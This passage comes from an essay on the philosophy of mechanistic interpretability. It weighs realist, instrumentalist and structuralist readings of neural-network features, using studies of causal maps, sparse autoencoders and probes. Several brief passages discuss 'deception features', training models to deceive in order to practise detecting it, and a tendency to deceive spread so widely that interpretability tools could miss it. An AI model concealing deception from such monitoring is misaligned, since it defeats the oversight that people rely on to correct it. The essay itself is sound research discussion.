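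The proof guarantees that such a map exists but not that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. On the task with four objects, linear maps fitted the natural algorithm much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which might suggest that the variables become harder to separate there. But non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer.

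They also tested networks that do not solve the task, to which the theorem does not apply. With a complex enough map, they reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50. When the task was to choose between two names, such as Juana and Kristi, they reached 100 per cent on untrained language models. These networks had learned nothing, so the algorithm must have come largely from the map.

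An algorithm that copies A and then computes the answer was harder to fit. It stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, even on the trained network. The theorem still applies in principle, but Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were not powerful enough to fit this algorithm in practice.

### Reasons for restricting the map

The theorem does not apply if only linear maps are allowed, and linear maps also gave more sensible results in the experiments. As one of the language models learned to choose between names, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear representation, but said they could not formally justify doing so. The linear map sometimes did better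 than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task.

The restriction to linear maps needs a justification that doesn't assume networks represent things linearly, since that is partly what researchers want to find out. One justification is that neurons compute weighted sums, which makes a variable easier to use if it lies along a direction. But this makes linear representation only likely. The restriction also doesn't rule out false positives, because the direction that combined h₁ and h₂ in the invented network was linear.

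Researchers can also require the map to work on new kinds of input. In another experiment with names, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and accuracy fell sharply. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names. This test is better justified than a preference for simple maps, because the algorithm is supposed to work for any two names. If a map works only for the names it was trained on, researchers have not found that algorithm in the network.

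### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues approached the problem by counting. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

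They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for neurons that matched their steps. Such algorithms can differ even when they compute the same function. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both algorithms they tested fitted the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

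One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1. It computes OR if we count a sum of 1 or 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on". Both interpretations are correct but incomplete, and later neurons may be consistent with either.

Some of the 45,543 explanations probably differ only in trivial ways. A circuit that computes XOR may still compute it with an unnecessary connection added, and the search would count the two versions separately. The choice of logic gates also creates some of the ambiguity, since "this neuron adds its inputs" was not one of the allowed descriptions. But two different algorithms still passed the same causal test, which is the main problem.

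Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, though going beyond four gates made no clear further difference. A network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity, so the problem might be less severe in a large language model, but nobody has shown this. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

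### What could make the answer unique

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one, and they ask why we should reject a different account just because it needs one more neuron. Training does not generally favor networks that use the fewest neurons possible. Méloux and colleagues instead suggest stricter causal tests, in which researchers must account for all the network's states and justify whatever their explanation leaves out. In the invented grammar network, researchers applying such a test would find that they could not justify leaving out h₃.

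Joshi and colleagues look for assumptions that make the answer identifiable, which means that the evidence fixes it. The basic difficulty appears even when everything is linear. Suppose that a network combines some underlying variables c into an activation h = Ac, where A is a matrix. For any invertible matrix R, we can also write

h = (AR)(R⁻¹c).

We can describe the same activations using different variables, R⁻¹c. We cannot work out which variables are right from more data of the same kind unless we know something else about the variables.

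One solution is to use pairs of inputs that differ in only some of the variables. In the simplest case, each pair differs in a single variable, so the difference between the two activations points along that variable's direction. Enough pairs reveal the directions of all the variables that change. Joshi and colleagues describe a method based on this idea, the sparse shift autoencoder, which can recover the variables even when researchers do not know which ones changed. The answer is unique except for the order and scale of the variables, which do not affect what they represent.

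This assumption is easier to defend than a general preference for sparsity, because it concerns the inputs, which researchers can partly control. For example, they can change a film review from positive to negative while keeping it about the same film. If topic and sentiment always change together in their pairs, the method will recover a mixture of the two, and more pairs of that kind will not separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Someone without a magnet cannot tell them apart.

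## Realist and instrumentalist readings of network features

If two dictionaries of features fit a network's activations equally well, a realist about features thinks one may describe how the network computes while the other does not, even if nobody has a way to tell which. An instrumentalist sees no reason to believe in either and uses whichever works better. Both can accept every result from probes, autoencoders and interventions, and disagree only about what the results are evidence for.

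### A no-miracles argument for networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the no-miracles argument to networks and then again to researchers' explanations of networks. The argument about networks runs:

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about data they have never met, in tasks from classifying images to writing code.
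2. If a network's representations and computations did not at least roughly match things and laws in its training data, and so in the world, this success would be a miracle.
3. We should prefer an explanation that involves no miracle.
4. So the network probably represents real things, and its internal workings contain an implicit explanation of its answers.

They call this implicit explanation the *ur-explanation*, meaning the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. The argument about researchers' explanations starts from there:

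1. Suppose that an explanation correctly predicts the relevant information in the activations at every layer.
2. Suppose also that the activations behave as representations should when researchers intervene on them.
3. It would be a great coincidence if explanations like this were routinely wrong.
4. So this one probably comes close to the ur-explanation.

Networks are clearly successful, and Darrell Rowbottom and colleagues argued in 2024 that if the no-miracles argument works for scientific theories, it works for AI systems too. But the inference from the training data to the world in line 2 of the argument about networks is too quick. A network that detects pneumonia from hospitals' metal markers will predict well on new X-rays from the same hospitals, though it has learned nothing about lungs, so its success shows only that it has learned some regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves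 accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

Even where the conclusion is right, it has little bearing on the dispute about features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the network, such as a direction, and for what that part represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle and what it represents the content. A network's success is evidence about content, but the dispute over dictionaries is about vehicles, and two networks could represent the same regularities while organising their activations quite differently.

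### Tests that false explanations pass

The argument about researchers' explanations does concern vehicles. Its third line depends on how hard it is for a false explanation to succeed. Suppose that an explanation starts with a 50 per cent chance of being correct, and that correct explanations pass a test nine times in ten. Passing the test raises that chance to about 95 per cent if false explanations pass one time in twenty, but only to about 53 per cent if they pass eight times in ten.

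Some common tests seem to give little support to realism about network features, because success on them would be no miracle even if the features were not real. Heap and colleagues found that latents from networks with random weights were often about as easy to describe as latents from trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues got nearly the same scores from autoencoders whose directions had stayed close to random starting points as from ordinary ones.

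Ayonrinde and Jaburi require good descriptions and also success at every layer and under intervention. The added requirements help only if researchers restrict how they match the explanation to the network. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible enough map to match an algorithm perfectly to language models that had learned nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak to show that an explanation is faithful.

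The argument is much stronger for their own example, a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and others of a small network that adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after division by 113. On Nanda's account, the network works as follows:

1. For a handful of whole numbers k, it turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, and does the same with b. This arranges the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock.
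2. It combines the results to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the sine in a similar way.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, its highest value, only when c is the correct remainder.

Removing any of the chosen frequencies made the network's answers worse, but removing the others did not. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that similar networks can learn a different method for the same task, so Nanda's explanation could easily have been wrong about this network. A false explanation would have been very unlikely to pass these tests. But the network is tiny and does only one task, and few explanations of large language models are nearly as complete.

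Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that a network's ur-explanation is unique, but an explanation's success cannot show that it is the only one. Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms that passed the same causal test on one small network. Matching a network's activations at every layer is not enough either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a list of every calculation the network performs would match them perfectly, but they do not count it as a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A realist therefore needs a further standard for choosing among accurate descriptions.

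### Using features without believing in them

According to Joshi and colleagues, a constructive empiricist would treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to organise what we observe. The empiricist could use its latents for prediction and control without claiming that they are the network's real concepts.

Van Fraassen's distinction between what people can and cannot observe is hard to apply inside a network, because researchers can print every activation and calculate a latent's strength from the activations by a known formula. Someone who is agnostic about electrons is unsure whether electrons exist. A latent's direction does exist, since every direction in the activation space does, but we can doubt whether the network's computation divides up along it. Constructive empiricism about features therefore amounts to agnosticism about which description of the computation is correct, and van Fraassen's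 reasons for distrusting the unobservable do not support it.

Joshi and colleagues offer a more useful distinction, between ontological faithfulness and instrumental adequacy. A "deception feature" is faithful if it corresponds to something the network really computes with. It is adequate if interventions on it reliably have the effects researchers want. They think much research implies faithfulness while showing only adequacy. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half used wording that could suggest more than the method had established. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", and acknowledge that such verbs may be only a convention of the field, so the study is better evidence about how researchers write than about what they believe.

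Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability in realist terms, as requiring explanations that refer to real entities. Under this definition, someone who is agnostic about whether features are real would not be doing mechanistic interpretability, however well their methods worked.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others argued for judging methods by their usefulness. They proposed that researchers choose practical tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and measure progress by results on those tasks. For example, someone who wants to detect deception in deployed models might practise on models deliberately trained to deceive. This approach is a reasonable response to tests that random features can pass.

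Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task matters only if it carries over to the real one. Several accounts of a model's internal workings may explain success on the practice task, and some of them may imply failure elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They want researchers to state their assumptions so that people can predict such failures.

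An instrumentalist can accept this good objection to stopping at the practice task. Rephrased questions and new data are just harder tests of usefulness, and a tool is more useful when we know where it will fail. Joshi and colleagues say that identifiability concerns which structure the evidence can recover, not which entities exist. Their reply therefore supports higher standards of evidence more than it supports realism.

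### Real patterns

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett proposed a position between realism and instrumentalism. He held that a pattern in some data is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. He was mainly interested in beliefs. If we know what someone believes about the weather, we can predict that they will take an umbrella without knowing the state of every cell in their brain. For Dennett, this makes beliefs more than a convenient fiction, even if nothing in the brain corresponds neatly to each one.

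To see how his test would apply to features, take the network that represents three colours and three shapes, and suppose that all nine combinations are equally common:

- A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape has six directions. To specify an input, we choose one of three colours and one of three shapes, which takes 2 × log₂ 3 ≈ 3.17 bits.
- A dictionary with a latent for each combination has nine directions. To specify an input, we choose one of nine, which takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

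The description of each input is equally long with either dictionary, but the dictionary of six is itself a third shorter. Dennett's test therefore favours separate latents for "blue" and "square", whereas the sparsity penalty favoured a single latent for "blue square". In 2024, Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed that researchers choose autoencoders by total description length, including the dictionary.

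However, the result depends on the data. If every square were blue, every circle red and every triangle green, three combined latents would give the shortest description. A pattern in the activations may also come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned, as happens in networks with random weights. So to learn about the network's computation from the pattern, we must include the network's behavior after interventions in the data, and the description must predict that behavior too.

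Dennett also allowed that two people can find different patterns in the same data, because one accepts more errors in return for a simpler description, and that both patterns may be real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that the right precision depends on what the interpreter wants to do. This is hard to reconcile with a unique ur-explanation, unless the ur-explanation is more detailed than any an interpreter would want.

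Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has a "One True Decomposition". Biologists describe a neuron's firing as a single event in one explanation and as the opening and closing of ion channels in another, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, it's not necessarily a failure if a larger dictionary splits one latent into several.

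Pluralism is less helpful in the "blue square" case. A pluralist can say that each dictionary is useful for some purpose, but that leaves open whether the network stores colour and shape separately.

### Structure without units

Joshi and colleagues lean towards a structuralist answer, comparing latents to coordinates. A surveyor can record a tree's position as distances north and east, or as a distance and a bearing, and the distance from the tree to a house is the same either way. Similarly, the evidence about a network may leave us with many descriptions that we can translate into one another. A structuralist believes only in the relations these descriptions share and does not ask which set of latents is the true one.

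Max Newman pointed out a difficulty for structuralism in 1928. Any collection with enough members can have any structure we like, because we can define relations among the members that produce it. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps raises a similar difficulty for networks.

Structural correspondences are easy to find, as Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* One of Williams's examples is a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, which found that the similarities among language models' activations for colour words partly match the similarities among the colours themselves. This could be a coincidence, or the activations could match something else that matches the colours, such as the way people use colour words.

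Williams holds that a correspondence gives rise to representation only if the system exploits it. In a rat's brain, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so their connections form a kind of map. If the rat plans its route with this map and does worse when the map is less accurate, it is exploiting the correspondence. A structuralist about networks needs the same kind of evidence.

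It is unclear how many researchers hold any of these views. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five influential papers by the kind of structuralism they implied. Three treated structure as something that people and training methods impose, a position Culcu calls structural idealism, and none implied structural realism. But only one person classified the papers, which date from 2016 to 2020, before the recent work on sparse autoencoders.

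### The strong feature hypothesis

Most interpretability researchers accept that networks represent some variables as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the much bolder claim that a network's entire computation works on such directions, and that each one has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If this were true, a large enough dictionary of these directions would describe the network completely, and safety researchers could search it for dangerous entries.

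Critics of this hypothesis, including some who work on sparse autoencoders, doubt that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" looks simple, but it could also be a compound of all the breeds. A larger dictionary also does not always improve understanding. An autoencoder with one latent for every example in the data could reconstruct all the data without explaining any of it.

They also doubt that every variable in a computation has a meaning outside it. Many programs contain a counter that records how many times a step has run. The counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output, and we can understand it only by reading the program. Researchers who interpret latents by looking at the texts that activate them would probably miss a variable like this.

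Dennett also held that a system can know something without representing it explicitly, which raises a further objection. A chess program may store the board position explicitly but not the rule for how a knight moves, because that knowledge is spread across many parts of the program. It may also choose a move because it came out best in a long search, without any variable that records the reason. If a model's tendency to deceive were spread out like this, no entry in the dictionary would reveal it. Even a correct entry can leave the main question open, since knowing that a latent tracks Arabic text doesn't tell us whether the network recognises the alphabet or the grammar.

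These objections apply to the idea of a complete catalogue of features, not to belief in particular features. Someone can believe that the Othello network uses a variable for "mine" and still think that much of its computation has no such variables.

A feature could also be real but unintelligible to us. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the term "alien concepts" to concepts that a network uses but people could never understand. They conjecture that few or none of these are important to how networks behave. They say that mechanistic interpretability depends on this conjecture, but they offer no argument for it.

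### Conditions for representation and belief

Philosophers have also proposed conditions that a particular feature has to meet. In 2023 Jacqueline Harding set out three for saying that activations represent a property. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paraphrase, they are:

- **Information.** The activations correlate with the property well enough for a probe to predict it.
- **Use.** The network relies on this information, so removing it makes the network worse at its task.
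- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. If researchers transplant the relevant information from another input, the network should treat its present input as having the property when it does not.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein later proposed four conditions for a representation in a language model to count as something like a belief. It should be accurate about matters the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, marking truth the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output.

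The "mine" direction for one square of the Othello board largely meets Harding's conditions. A linear probe reads it almost perfectly. When researchers change the network's encoding of an opponent's disc to "mine", the network misrepresents the board and predicts moves for a position that differs from the one in the game. The evidence that the network uses this information is strong but slightly indirect, because the researchers replaced the information instead of erasing it.

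The direction is a weaker candidate for a belief. It is accurate, and the network uses it. Part of its coherence comes from the probe, which the researchers designed so that the probabilities of "mine", "yours" and "empty" always add up to one. A fairer test of coherence would compare the directions after two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. Uniformity hardly applies, because the network deals with only one subject and each square has its own directions. Nothing found so far marks truth in general. The truth probes for language models were meant to find such a marker, but several failed on statements containing "not".

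In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. They collect five conditions from different theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. Their evidence that internal states carry information includes the Othello probes.

However, Harding's three conditions are not enough for realism about vehicles. The direction that combined h₁ and h₂ in the invented grammar network meets them all, even though the network never uses it without intervention. A probe could read the subject's number from that direction, and removing it and patching it each disrupted the choice of verb.

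One condition that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss might exclude the accidental combination. On some theories, a state represents something only if a process like natural selection produced it for that purpose, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process. Training would have favoured the number that really controls the verb over this combination. But to apply this condition, researchers need evidence about what training favoured, which the interventions do not provide.

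### How far the comparison with physics goes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to infer from what they could see. This report adds its own, more detailed comparison with Bohr's atom and the nuclear models.

A selective realist asks which part of a description was responsible for its successful predictions. In the case of the "coffee" latent that responded to "coffin", the label was not responsible. To find out what Sommerfeld's derivation depended on, philosophers had to rewrite it on paper and argue about what was left. Researchers can test whether a network depends on a direction by removing that direction and running the network again.

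A structural realist looks for structure that survives a change of dictionary. The plane containing "blue" and "square" survives the move to a dictionary with "blue square", much as Fresnel's equations survived the move to Maxwell's theory. The survival of Fresnel's equations is impressive because Maxwell started from quite different assumptions about light. Two autoencoders, however, are usually trained on the same data and for sparsity, so the structure that survives may reflect only this shared training.

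Rival dictionaries, like rival nuclear models, succeed while dividing the same object differently. But the liquid-drop and shell models differed on a matter of fact, how often nucleons collide. Dictionaries with six and nine latents may give the same reconstruction of every activation. In that case, they are more like nuclear descriptions related by a mathematical transformation that changes how often nucleons come close together without changing any measurable result. A perspectival realist could call both dictionaries correct, but the two might not make any conflicting claims.

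Researchers can sometimes decide between two accounts of a network feature by experiment. Suppose one researcher claims that a neuron in a later layer responds only to blue squares, and another claims that it adds separate responses to "blue" and "square". They can settle the matter by showing the network a blue circle.

Researchers can inspect and change every weight and activation in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist having perfect knowledge of the fundamental particles and being able to move each atom at will. Critics of Bohr's atom could question whether anything like an unobserved orbit existed, but nobody thinks that a network has hidden weights. The dispute is about whether one description of the weights and activations is privileged, and it has factual consequences wherever the descriptions predict different behaviour.

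Interventions on networks are also quick, exact and easy to repeat. This is mostly an advantage, but it lets researchers run so many tests that more of them succeed by chance. If researchers test 1,000 useless directions and one in twenty passes by chance, about 50 will seem to work. Physicists in 1913 had far fewer experiments to choose from.

Philosophers can compare Sommerfeld's assumptions with Dirac's theory, but there is no successor theory of neural networks against which to check claims about a language model's features. Researchers can partly make up for this by building networks whose workings they know in advance. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues published a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a network, so researchers can test whether their methods recover the program. A method that passes this test may still fail on a network that has learned its own solution.

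Because there is no successor theory, Stanford's objection about choosing with hindsight doesn't apply to realists about features. They have to say now which features later research will confirm, and they may be wrong.
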